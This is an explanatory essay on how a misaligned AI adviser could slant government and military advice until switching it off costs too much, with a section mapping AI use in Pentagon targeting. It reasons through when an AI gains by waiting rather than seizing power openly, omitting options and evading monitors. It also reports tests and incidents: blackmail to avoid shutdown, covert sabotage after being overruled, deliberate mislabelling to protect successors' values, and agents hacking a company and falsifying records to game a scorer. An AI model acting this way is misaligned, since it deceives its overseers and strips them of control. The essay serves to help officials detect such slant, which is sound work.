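# How a misaligned AI adviser could become impossible for a government to switch off

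## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Governments have begun to use artificial intelligence for work that staff officers and civil servants used to do alone, such as summarising reports, forecasting what a rival or a market will do, and drafting options and recommending one of them. An AI system that does this work is an AI adviser. Humans keep the legal power to decide, and the system supplies some of the information and advice they use. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could cause serious harm, argue that this role alone could give an AI with hidden aims lasting influence over a state, without a coup. Military and political leaders would come to rely on the system because its advice was good, but a small part of that advice would serve its own aims. By the time anybody grew suspicious, the government would be unwilling to accept the losses from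 switching it off.

Switching off here means withdrawing the system from use by halting it, removing it from networks or replacing it. The switching-off loss is everything a government loses by doing so, including capability, time, money and its position relative to rivals. In this argument, a system is "impossible to switch off" when that loss is greater than the government will accept. Officials still have the means and the legal right to switch it off.

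The claim breaks down into five conditions, and it needs all of them:

1. An AI system has aims that its developers and users did not intend, hides them, and pursues them by advising.
2. Its advice reaches decisions that matter, such as troop movements, budgets or appointments.
3. Officials defer to it, meaning that they accept its advice without an independent check.
4. Slanted advice changes what officials decide, and nobody notices. Slanted advice is mostly accurate, but its selection or framing favours the adviser's own aims.
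5. Switching the system off becomes too costly, because the government depends on it, leaders dismiss the warnings and a rival nation is close behind.

Even a perfectly honest AI adviser could have wide reach, receive deference and be hard to switch off. These three conditions depend more on the government than on the AI, so an official can check them without first establishing the AI's aims. Only the hidden aims and the unnoticed slant require evidence about the AI itself. The conditions also reinforce one another. After years of deference, fewer staff can do the work unaided, which makes the AI harder to switch off and removes the people most likely to have noticed a slant.

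The idea dates back to at least 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, compared intelligent machines to a clever Greek slave who must often have dominated the actions of his less intelligent Roman master. He warned that with a fast enough machine "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, applied this worry to modern machine learning. He expected influence-seeking systems to gain ground at first by being useful and looking harmless, for instance by making "apparently-reasonable policy recommendations" so that more people would consult them. He thought leaders might one day find that their nominal authority no longer gave them control, and that states that held back would fall behind economically and militarily. Three texts from 2025 gave the argument its present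 form. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues) set it inside a race between American and Chinese AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang) called AI in military command and control increasingly essential to a state's strength. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues) argued that humans could lose their influence without any AI planning it.

### How training can leave aims nobody intended

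The adviser in this argument would run on a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task. A frontier model is a very large network of numbers, called weights, which programmers don't write by hand. Instead, training adjusts the weights over a huge number of examples to raise the model's score on some measure. At first the measure is how well the model predicts text, and later it is how well its answers and actions rate. Developers choose the measure, but they do not directly choose what the network comes to track in order to score well on it.

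An "aim" here is a persistent tendency to steer towards some outcome, whether or not the system is conscious. A system is misaligned when its learned aims differ from those its developers and users intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment written for policymakers, describes two ways this can happen. In the first, the goal that developers specify is an imperfect proxy for the one they intend. In one experiment the report cites, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. This result is a concern for AI advisers because most of an adviser's job is convincing people.

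The other way is for a model to learn the wrong general lesson from its training data. For example, an adviser's training cases might all happen to reward the cautious option. The adviser might then learn to recommend whatever the facts support, or it might just learn to recommend caution. Both lessons would produce the same scores until a case came up where caution was a mistake.

Neither route by itself produces a system that conceals anything, but Christiano's essay argues that training could. Training keeps whatever scores well, and a system that sought influence, for whatever reason, would score well because good performance is how a system comes to be trusted and widely used. The score therefore cannot distinguish it from a system with the intended aims. Giving more responsibility to systems that seem nice may only make seeming nice the best strategy for gaining influence. However,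 Christiano also noted that training changes a system gradually and might settle on roughly the right aims before the system is sophisticated enough to game anything. He wrote that he did not know how often training would produce influence-seekers. In 2019, his argument about what training selects for had no experimental support.

### Signing a decision and controlling it

Suppose a minister has ten possible responses to a border incident, and an adviser must cut them to three. The ten can be ranked by what the minister would prefer if she knew everything about each. If the adviser favours her sixth choice, it can present that option with two from the bottom four, and the minister, choosing freely and carefully, will pick the sixth. The adviser can do this for any option except her two worst, without including a false sentence in the briefing.

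An adviser that showed a minister only poor options would risk being noticed, because she would probably ask what happened to the rest. But if the adviser favours the option she would rank second, it only has to leave out the one she would rank first. The loss on that one decision is small and hard to see. Several hundred such omissions, all leaning the same way, could amount to a policy that no minister chose.

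*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided, whoever signs. The minister still has all of the formal authority but has lost much of the real authority.

Their model also explains why a sensible person would let this happen. A principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate) are choosing among projects. With probability *E* the boss learns enough to pick her own best project, which is worth *B* to her. Otherwise she depends on the subordinate, who is informed with probability *e* and proposes his own favourite. That project is worth α*B* to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. Before the cost of her own effort, she can expect

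*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

In an illustrative case, the boss is informed 20% of the time, the subordinate is informed 90% of the time, and *B* is 100. She can expect about 78 if their interests agree well (α = 0.8) and about 42 if they agree badly (α = 0.3), compared with 20 if she has no subordinate. She therefore does better to rubber-stamp even a poorly matched subordinate's proposals than to do without him, and his proposals then settle 72% of the decisions.

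This kind of deference is a reasonable response to knowing less than one's adviser. It differs from automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated output and discount whatever contradicts it. Training officials to be more sceptical might reduce automation bias, but it would do little for a minister who defers because she has forty decisions to make by evening. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that shift real authority to subordinates while formal authority stays where it was.

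The model takes α as given and greater than zero, so the boss can count on the subordinate's favourite being worth something to her. It does not cover a subordinate with hidden aims, where she cannot count on this. A minister might estimate α at 0.8 from an adviser's long and excellent record, while the true figure is negative for the few decisions that affect the adviser's own aims. She could learn nothing about those decisions from good advice on everything else.

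### An old problem with officials

Aghion and Tirole built on the sociologist Max Weber, who described the same imbalance between rulers and their staff early in the twentieth century. In *Bureaucracy*, Weber wrote that the political master always stands towards the trained official as "a dilettante facing the expert", whether the master is a monarch, a parliament or an electorate. Frederick the Great's angry decrees to abolish serfdom came to nothing because officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur. Weber thought an absolute monarch was in some ways weaker than a constitutional one, because the absolute monarch learns only from his officials, while the constitutional monarch also learns from public criticism.

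As a partial remedy, rulers had experts check one another in councils, but this does not always work. A fuller English version of *Bureaucracy* describes the Russian tsar, whose ministries fought each other with long memoranda that he could not judge. A government that buys a second AI adviser to watch the first could end up in the same position if nobody on its staff can tell which is right.

Weber also gives a reason to doubt part of the claim. He denied that being indispensable is the same as having power, since slave economies could not run without slaves, yet the slaves did not rule. Wiener's example of the clever Greek is compatible with this because it describes a different kind of work. The Greek was a philosopher who advised his master. A state could depend on AI for its logistics or its payroll, with an enormous switching-off cost, without giving it any say in policy. Dependence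 turns into influence only when the system also shapes what leaders believe, so a high switching-off cost cannot support the claim without reach, deference and slant.

It also matters whether the adviser can be replaced. Weber observed that monarchs could resist their officials' power partly because others were always waiting for promotion. The equivalent for an AI adviser would be another system, or a trained human staff, ready to take over the work.

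### Having a switch and knowing when to use it

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Among other things, this requires a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. An AI adviser leaves intervention to humans but takes over much of the sensing. Wiener used locomotor ataxia to illustrate this kind of problem. A patient may have sound muscles and still be unable to stand because he cannot sense the position of his body. A government with a working off switch has the same problem if all its information about the adviser comes through the adviser.

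Wiener was mostly concerned with machines so fast that they finish acting before humans understand what they are doing. That concern applies less well to a system that briefs a cabinet once a week. In that case, people would be slow to react because the slant in the system's advice would be hard to see, and because convincing colleagues that it exists would take time.

The *International AI Safety Report* uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. It separates active loss of control, in which systems act to undermine human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they gradually lose control. The adviser claim involves both. The adviser's hidden aims and slanted advice fit the active kind, but it becomes impossible to remove mainly because of human habits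 and budgets, which fit the passive kind.

### Neighbouring risks

Under the adviser claim, the constitution stays intact and every order carries a valid signature, so safeguards triggered by illegal acts would not take effect. This differs from an open coup, in which someone visibly breaks the law and soldiers and officials have to choose whom to obey.

The claim also leaves out humans who use AI to seize or hold power, which is the concern of writers on AI-enabled coups. In those cases the AI may be doing exactly what somebody told it to do, and investigators can look for that person, whereas a misaligned adviser has no conspirator behind it. The two could still look much alike to a minister. If a supplier or a foreign intelligence service had deliberately slanted the advice, the analysis here of reach, deference and what the government would lose by switching the adviser off would apply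 unchanged.

Simple error is the hardest of these to tell apart from what the claim describes. Even an honest adviser will sometimes leave the best option off the list. Random mistakes should favour no particular outcome over many decisions, so a consistent slant suggests something other than random error. It does not prove that the adviser has an aim, since a model's advice can also be slanted by its training data or by a tendency to tell people what they would like to hear. Stronger evidence would be a slant that appears mainly on decisions affecting the adviser's own position, or one that disappears whenever somebody is checking. Finding either pattern requires comparing many briefings.

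## Judging whether a misaligned AI would choose to advise rather than seize power

Instead of advising, a misaligned AI could try to take control openly, or copy itself out of its developer's computers and hide. The claim depends on the AI giving good advice for years and slanting a small part of it.

One reason to expect this is that a system can pursue almost any aim better while it is running. Suppose an AI adviser has come to favour ever more public spending on computing research. It cannot promote that aim once the government has withdrawn it, so it has a reason to stay in use even if it has no fear of death or attachment to itself. *AI 2027* applies this reasoning to groups. In its account, individual copies of an AI would not mind shutdown, because developers routinely stop copies, but the whole population of copies would tend to preserve itself and extend its influence, much as human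 organisations do. The reasoning fails for aims that end soon. A system that aims only for a high score on its current task gains nothing from being in service next year.

Even an AI that could plausibly seize power in a coup might hold back because humans could probably still "pull the plug", according to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*. A failed attempt would also make its aims clear. The 2026 follow-up, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, argues that an AI that escaped and hid would have little computing power, no innocent explanation if it were found and no powerful allies. A government that willingly ran the AI would provide computing power, a legitimate reason for it to be running and a powerful ally. The follow-up predicts that such an AI would do best with governments that have no comparable system of their own, since they would lose the most by cutting it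 off.

An AI breaks no rules by advising, and it earns trust by doing good work, as Christiano argued. Officials would also show a trusted adviser more of their papers, because it would need the information to advise them.

The argument does not depend on the AI being a superhuman persuader. *AI 2027* describes one, but adds that its story would still make sense if the AI had only the political skill of a typical corporate lobbyist. Lobbyists seldom change anyone's convictions, but they offer a usable draft when an official is short of time, and they know who else might support it. An AI adviser could do this for every office at once, and on most subjects its advice might be the best available. Officials would also make this easier, because many would already believe a plausible account of why the system deserved trust and would have more urgent things to worry about. The comparison is inexact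 in one respect, because human lobbyists usually face other lobbyists working for the opposite side. A government that kept its other sources of advice would keep some of that opposition. Persuasion experiments address the separate question of how much slanted advice influences people.

All of this assumes that the AI weighs its options over years. *AI 2027* acknowledges that researchers do not agree on what aims advanced AI systems will have, and offers its own account as one hypothesis.

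### Truthful until a large matter arrives

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985), an economics paper, models a decision-maker who has to rely on an adviser without knowing whether he is a friend who shares her goals or an enemy who wants the opposite. Both would make the same promises, so she can judge him only by what he does. They deal with each other repeatedly, and some decisions matter far more than others. An enemy who lies at the first opportunity gains a little and loses her trust. He does better to give accurate, useful advice while the stakes are low, and to mislead her when a decision is worth more to him than the trust he would lose.

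Suppose the enemy gains the full value of a decision by lying about it, but the person he advises always finds out afterwards and never believes him again. He expects a long run of decisions worth 1 each and, at some unknown date, one worth 200. Lying about an ordinary decision would gain him 1 but lose him the chance to gain 200, so he will tell the truth, perhaps for years, until the large decision arrives.

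An adviser's good record is weaker evidence of loyalty than a leader might think. Suppose she starts with a 10% suspicion that he is an enemy. If an enemy would be accurate on every small matter, she would see a hundred accurate briefings from either kind of adviser, and her suspicion should still be 10%. If an enemy would give himself away on 2% of small matters, the same hundred briefings should lower her suspicion to about 1.5%. A good record should reassure her only to the extent that a disloyal adviser would have had trouble producing it. Human spies slip up because they get tired, run short of money or drink too much. A very capable AI might slip up less, although present systems do so quite often.

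Sobel's model fits an AI adviser imperfectly. In the model, the decision-maker learns of the lie after the event, but a minister may never learn which option her adviser left off the list. This makes the AI case worse, because an adviser whose slant nobody can see has no need to save its credibility for one great deception and can take a small advantage every week. A second difference is more reassuring. The enemy in the model knows from the start that he is an enemy and plans accordingly, while training might produce a system with muddled aims and no plan. Such a system would probably slant small matters as readily as large ones, giving officials more chances to catch it.

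One countermeasure is to stage a major decision and watch what the adviser does. This works only if the adviser mistakes the staged decision for a real one.

### When waiting pays

Each year of waiting carries some risk that people discover the system's aims and remove it. Let *p* be the chance that an open seizure of power succeeds now, *q* the chance of success after *n* years of advising, and *h* the yearly chance of exposure. The patient course then succeeds with probability

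*q*(1 − *h*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Suppose an attempt to seize power openly now would succeed with probability 0.3, while ten years of advising without exposure would raise the chance of success to 0.9. If the yearly chance of exposure is 5%, advising first succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.54, so the AI does better to wait. If it is 15%, that probability falls to about 0.18, and the AI does better to act now. The two options are equally likely to succeed when the yearly chance of exposure is a little over 10%.

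| Yearly chance of exposure | Success after five years of advising | Success after ten years of advising |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| 5% | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| 15% | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 20% | 0.29 | 0.10 |

The middle column assumes that five years of trust are worth as much as ten, which is generous to the AI. The results show how sensitive the argument is to the exposure rate, which a government can influence, but they don't predict what a real system would do, because nobody has measured any of the inputs.

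"Exposure" here has to mean discovery followed by removal. If officials have a 15% chance each year of noticing something wrong, but their superiors act on only one warning in three, the effective rate of exposure is 5% a year and the figure for the patient course returns to 0.54.

Better detection and protection against open seizure work best together, because better detection alone can give a system a reason to seize power openly. If a government raised the exposure rate from 5% to 15% and did nothing else, a calculating system would have a reason to try an open seizure, with a 0.3 chance of success. If the government also cut that chance to 0.1, the system would still prefer advising, but its chance of success would be only 0.18.

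The calculation also assumes that the system cares as much about success in ten years as about success today. If it discounted the future by 10% a year, the 0.54 would be worth about 0.19 to it, and it would prefer the open attempt even at the lower exposure rate. A system with modest aims might prefer neither course, because it can satisfy most of those aims by ordinary work and has little reason to gamble.

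### Whether the adviser would last long enough

Rapid replacement is the strongest objection to the patient strategy, because ten years is far longer than a model stays current. In mid-2025 Anthropic's most capable models were the Claude 4 family. A year later, the models tested in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) included Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8. A government might keep a model in service after newer ones appear, because each new one needs testing and approval, but it is unlikely to keep it for a decade. An adviser that behaved well now for the sake of a gain in ten years would be helping perhaps its twentieth successor.

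The usual reply is that successors may share the adviser's aims, so it does not matter which of them gains power. To include this in the calculation, suppose that over ten years the government replaces the model once a year, the yearly chance of exposure is 5%, and each new model shares the old one's aims with probability *s*. The patient course then beats an open seizure with a 0.3 chance of success only if *s* is above about 0.94. With two replacements a year, *s* has to be above 0.97, so the reply holds only if aims almost always pass from one model to the next.

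Aims could persist from one model to the next without any AI system arranging it. Developers reuse data and methods, so whatever produced a flaw in one model may reproduce it in the next. But developers also fix flaws they can see, so an inherited aim would have to be one that nobody had noticed. For example, Anthropic changed its training after Claude 4 models blackmailed people in tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero for blackmail on the same kind of test.

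Otherwise the outgoing model would have to influence the training of the next. *AI 2027* describes an AI that does this while researching its own successor, and presents it as a difficult technical problem even then. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) lists two versions of this among the ways a model might contribute to catastrophe: poisoning the training data of future models, and planting hidden weaknesses in code to help future misaligned models. An adviser in a ministry takes no part in training unless copies of the same model also work for the developer, but it may brief officials on which system to buy next.

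Lynch and colleagues tested whether current models will misreport something to protect the values of later ones. They asked models to judge 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, for example because the work would support surveillance of citizens. Each judge had to label whether Sonnet had followed the instruction, and the correct answer was always no. In one condition, the researchers told the judges that developers would use that answer to train the refusal out of future models. Five Claude models then gave the wrong label in 62% to 86% of calls. When the researchers reversed the stated consequence, Opus 4.8's error rate on the same transcripts fell from 74% to 3%. Models from other developers erred in 1% to 14% of calls, but the transcripts featured values that Claude models are especially likely to defend. When given an explicit option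 to decline, the Claude judges mostly took it, but they still gave the wrong label in 4% to 27% of calls.

This is the best evidence for the reply about successors. The judges gave false reports to people who relied on them, in order to shape later models. But the values they were protecting were refusing to help with surveillance or refusing to cause distress to AI systems, and each false report took a single step. Passing on a secret political aim through twenty generations of models would be a much larger task.

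### Evidence of hidden aims

The main tests and incidents of 2025 and 2026 show AI systems doing some of the things that a long-term plan to gain political influence would require, usually for short-lived reasons. None of them shows a system that has such a plan.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic researchers put sixteen models in charge of email at a fictional company. In the best-known version, the model read that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and several rival models did so in about 80% or more. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave few other ways of avoiding replacement. The result supports the idea that models may act to stay in operation, but it counts against the idea that they would do so patiently, since blackmail reveals the model's aim to the victim. In one variant, the researchers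 stated that the replacement would share the model's goal, and some models still resorted to blackmail, although a system content to work through its successors would have had no reason to.

Kutasov and colleagues later traced the behaviour mainly to Claude 4's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations and included no practice at acting through software tools. They think the model treated the prompt in this unfamiliar setting as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories often do. The model misbehaved more when the AI character had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

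They then tried several remedies. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations cut its misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also gave good reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%. A far smaller set of examples, in which the model advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, together with stories of well-behaved AIs, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

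A fault that a few thousand training examples can fix looks more like a bad habit than something the model is deliberately hiding. But the training may only have taught the models to pass the test. Some of the results support this reading, since training on close imitations of the test improved the test score without improving results on a broader set of audits. Kutasov and colleagues accept that their audits cannot rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own.

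Lynch and colleagues looked for newer failures. In one simulation, an AI agent had objected to a research experiment but was overruled and told to run it. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs and openly interfered in 8 more. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The other ten models never did so in 200 runs, though they often intervened and told the team. In the case the study describes most fully, Gemini reported a routine success and admitted the interference only after the project leader asked specific questions about what had run. Officials can ask an AI adviser similar questions, but one honest answer in a simulation is weak evidence for relying on them.

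The same study found models coaching people to disclose confidential information. This is closer to the adviser's position, because the model acts through a human. But the study also gives reason to doubt that models have stable aims. In a simulated fraud, GPT-5.5 altered company records in the fraudster's favour in 13 of 20 runs. In other runs it refused to send his misleading notice, or warned the investors without telling him. This inconsistency makes it hard to believe that the model could be following a ten-year plan. The study was designed to find failures, so its rates don't describe ordinary use.

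A real incident in July 2026 provides a different kind of evidence. AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator, and one from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Ajeya Cotra wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had thought the agents might have been part of a test designed for groups, but they were separate agents that had organised themselves.

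The agents were trying to get a passing score. Many had received impossible tasks and hoped to trick the automated scorer into passing them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, though they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' data showed an interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7% did so on a small scale. Wherever the investigators saw reasoning about this, the target was the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary under the same title, added that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

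The incident weakens one part of the replacement objection. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, so an AI agent will sometimes act for a benefit it will not receive itself. In other respects the agents were unlike a patient adviser, since they attacked an outside company within days for the sake of a test score and lost access to it by 13 July. An adviser with the same habit would be more likely to tell officials whatever earned a good rating than to pursue a policy of its own. By agreement with OpenAI, the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

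Google's results for Gemini 4 Argon, a model it described in October 2026, are the most direct evidence against hidden aims. As *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* explains, Google gives a model coding tasks from Google's own safety research that include a chance to weaken a safeguard, which an honest model would have no reason to take. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage. In rare cases during training, however, it tried to game its grading.

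Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), also warns about a common way of checking a model's intentions, which is to read its written reasoning. It describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which training put pressure on the written reasoning. The model's mentions of cheating fell by 61%, so anyone reading only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving, but signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of its cheating that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

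### Models that recognise tests

A model might also behave well because it has recognised a test. In the 2025 blackmail experiments, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no such drop in the sabotage simulation. It wrote that it might be in a test in 12 of 20 runs, and it secretly interfered in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8. A model can recognise a test without writing so, so the true number of runs with test recognition could be higher in both experiments.

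The problem seems to be growing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Neither finding shows that the model has a hidden aim. A model could learn to recognise tests because its training contains so many of them.

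A clean result is less informative if the system can recognise tests, for the same reason that Sobel's decision-maker could learn little from a good record. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is misaligned. If a misaligned system would fail a test half the time, a pass should lower her estimate to about 5%. If it would recognise nine tests out of ten, behave perfectly in those, and fail half of the rest, a pass should lower her estimate only to about 9.5%.

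When Anthropic argued in 2025 that its models lacked consistent dangerous goals, it had to address the possibility that they recognised its tests and hid such goals. Part of its response was that the models had only a limited ability to reason subtly about evaluation, but this becomes less reassuring as models improve. It also ran its checks on models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned, to see whether the checks caught them. An official who receives a clean safety report from a supplier can ask how often the model appeared to recognise the tests and how often the same tests caught a model known to be misaligned.

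## Mapping where AI advice enters military and government decisions

An AI adviser can influence only the decisions that its output reaches. To find these decisions, an official can take one that her department has already made and trace it backwards from the signature. She asks who drafted the order, who recommended it, where the options came from, and what the people who wrote them had read. At each step she records whether an AI system produced or altered the material, how much material went into the system and how much came out, and whether the next person could read what it left out. Listing the department's AI systems is easier but less useful, because it doesn't show what a minister read before signing.

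Most large decisions pass through six stages:

| Stage | What an adviser could influence | What officials can still see for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting information | Which sources get attention, and what counts as worth reporting | The raw reports, if anybody has time to open them |
| Summarising | Emphasis, omissions, how certain a finding sounds | The original documents, by comparing a sample |
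| Ranking | What people read or act on first, and what falls below the cut-off | The full list, if the system keeps it |
| Generating options | Which courses of action anybody discusses | The options on the page, but none that the adviser left off |
| Recommending | Which option becomes the default | The stated reasons, and any rival advice |
| Drafting the order | Timing, scope, definitions and exceptions | The whole text before signing |

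Officials can see the most at the last stage, when they have the complete order in front of them, but by then little remains to decide. Requiring a human to approve every order therefore adds a check where officials could already see best. Missing options are the hardest to check because nobody can sample what the adviser never wrote down. To find out what is missing, an official has to have someone list the options before opening the adviser's list.

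For summaries and rankings, she can read a sample of what the system discarded, though this is more likely to reveal carelessness than targeted concealment. Suppose the system passes on 200 of 10,000 reports, and she reads 100 of the rest at random. If it has been careless and 2% of the rejected reports are important, she has an 87% chance of finding at least one of them. If it has deliberately hidden only five reports, all about one decision, her chance is about 5%. She would do better to pick a sensitive subject, such as the department's own AI budget, and read every rejected report on it.

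A slight bias also grows when one system handles several stages. Suppose a report that supports the system's preferred option has a 90% chance of passing each stage, and a report against it has an 80% chance. After four stages, 66% of the supporting reports remain but only 41% of the opposing ones. Someone who checked only one stage would find a gap of ten percentage points and could easily attribute it to chance.

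### Maven in the Iran campaign

The best-documented military case is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the US armed forces. It grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project to find objects in drone video. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the current software. By 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Image-recognition models put a yellow box around possible targets, and human analysts confirm or correct the labels. When a user selects a target, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user can compare these options by distance, fuel and time to strike, then order the strike from the same screen.

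Maven also includes large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery, said these models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop possible courses of action. By these accounts, Maven reaches all six stages. But much of this description comes from public demonstrations and Palantir's own documents, which show what the software can do but not what commanders did with it in a war.

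The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, and the American campaign was called Operation Epic Fury. According to CSIS, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, later put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. At the peak, Maven's language models processed about 20 billion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. A Pentagon spokesperson said Maven can search libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries or courses of action, but the Pentagon declined to give examples from the campaign.

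Accounts conflict on whether AI chose the targets. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Senior US officials said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the top-priority targets and help choose weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. But Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in June that a group of specialists still draws up target lists "independent of AI", and that AI then helps decide when to strike, given the weather and the position of friendly forces (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026). Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir would not comment on Maven's performance in the war,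 and it treated Maven's central role as an assumption.

The accounts may be partly compatible. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* suggests that the rate of adding targets fell as the original list ran out, because people need time to identify and validate new ones. If planners had an original list, they probably chose many of the first day's targets before the war. Maven could then have ranked those targets and matched weapons to them, rather than generating the list. This is a guess, and the planners may have used Maven's detections to build the list.

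Even on Michael's account, AI influences the order of strikes, and that order matters. At 300 to 500 strikes a day, a target ranked 900th waits two or three days. By then, a missile launcher may have moved or the two sides may have agreed to a ceasefire.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. He also said that AI could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control when AI leaves so little time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but this doesn't show how long each approval took, because many people could have worked at once and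 some targets may have been approved earlier.

Staffing is a better guide to how much people can check. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven matched the best targeting unit of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000, so each person was responsible for roughly a hundred times as much. Most of the saving may come from eliminating drudgery. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, recalled that analysts used to spend 97% of their time just getting the data together. But some of those 2,000 people would have noticed odd things while doing it.

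Final approval also doesn't correct bad information introduced earlier. On the first day, a strike killed at least 175 people at an Iranian school, reportedly because of out-of-date intelligence. No public evidence shows that AI caused the error, but the later stages failed to catch it.

Maven has kept spreading since the campaign. It had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), and Stanley said that his attention was shifting from tactical uses to supply chains, logistics and procurement. The Marine Corps widened its access from 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). This may be the most important detail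 for checking advice, because analysts could compare the older systems with one another, although moving between them was slow.

### Office work in the Pentagon

Many more people use GenAI.mil, a platform that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial chatbots. The Pentagon opened it in December 2025, when the department had 80,000 AI users. Michael said that by June 2026, 1.5 million of the department's 3.5 million people were using AI every day.

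The number of people is probably right, but they probably don't all use the platform "every day". The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, reported that over 1.6 million people had used it in its first six months and had entered "tens of millions of prompts". Even 99 million prompts would be about 62 per person, or one every three days. Some people surely use it constantly, so many others must have hardly touched it. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) also notes that adoption was still below half the workforce.

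Most of the uses officials describe are modest, such as writing a job description, but one of Michael's examples matters more for oversight. Staff who owe Congress an annual report can load the source papers into the system and get a draft in five hours, down from 200. Any slant in that draft would reach legislators who can't see the source papers. Michael did not say how much of the five hours is spent checking the draft.

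Stanley's *Written Statement for the Record*, submitted to a House subcommittee in May, describes another use of AI advice. AI agents on GenAI.mil, which carry out tasks with some independence, offer real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict in place of static manuals. Officers can still open the manuals, but the agents are meant to make that unnecessary. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is also starting a pilot programme in which AI will help manage the classification of documents. Classification determines who may read a document, so errors or bias there would affect who can check everything else.

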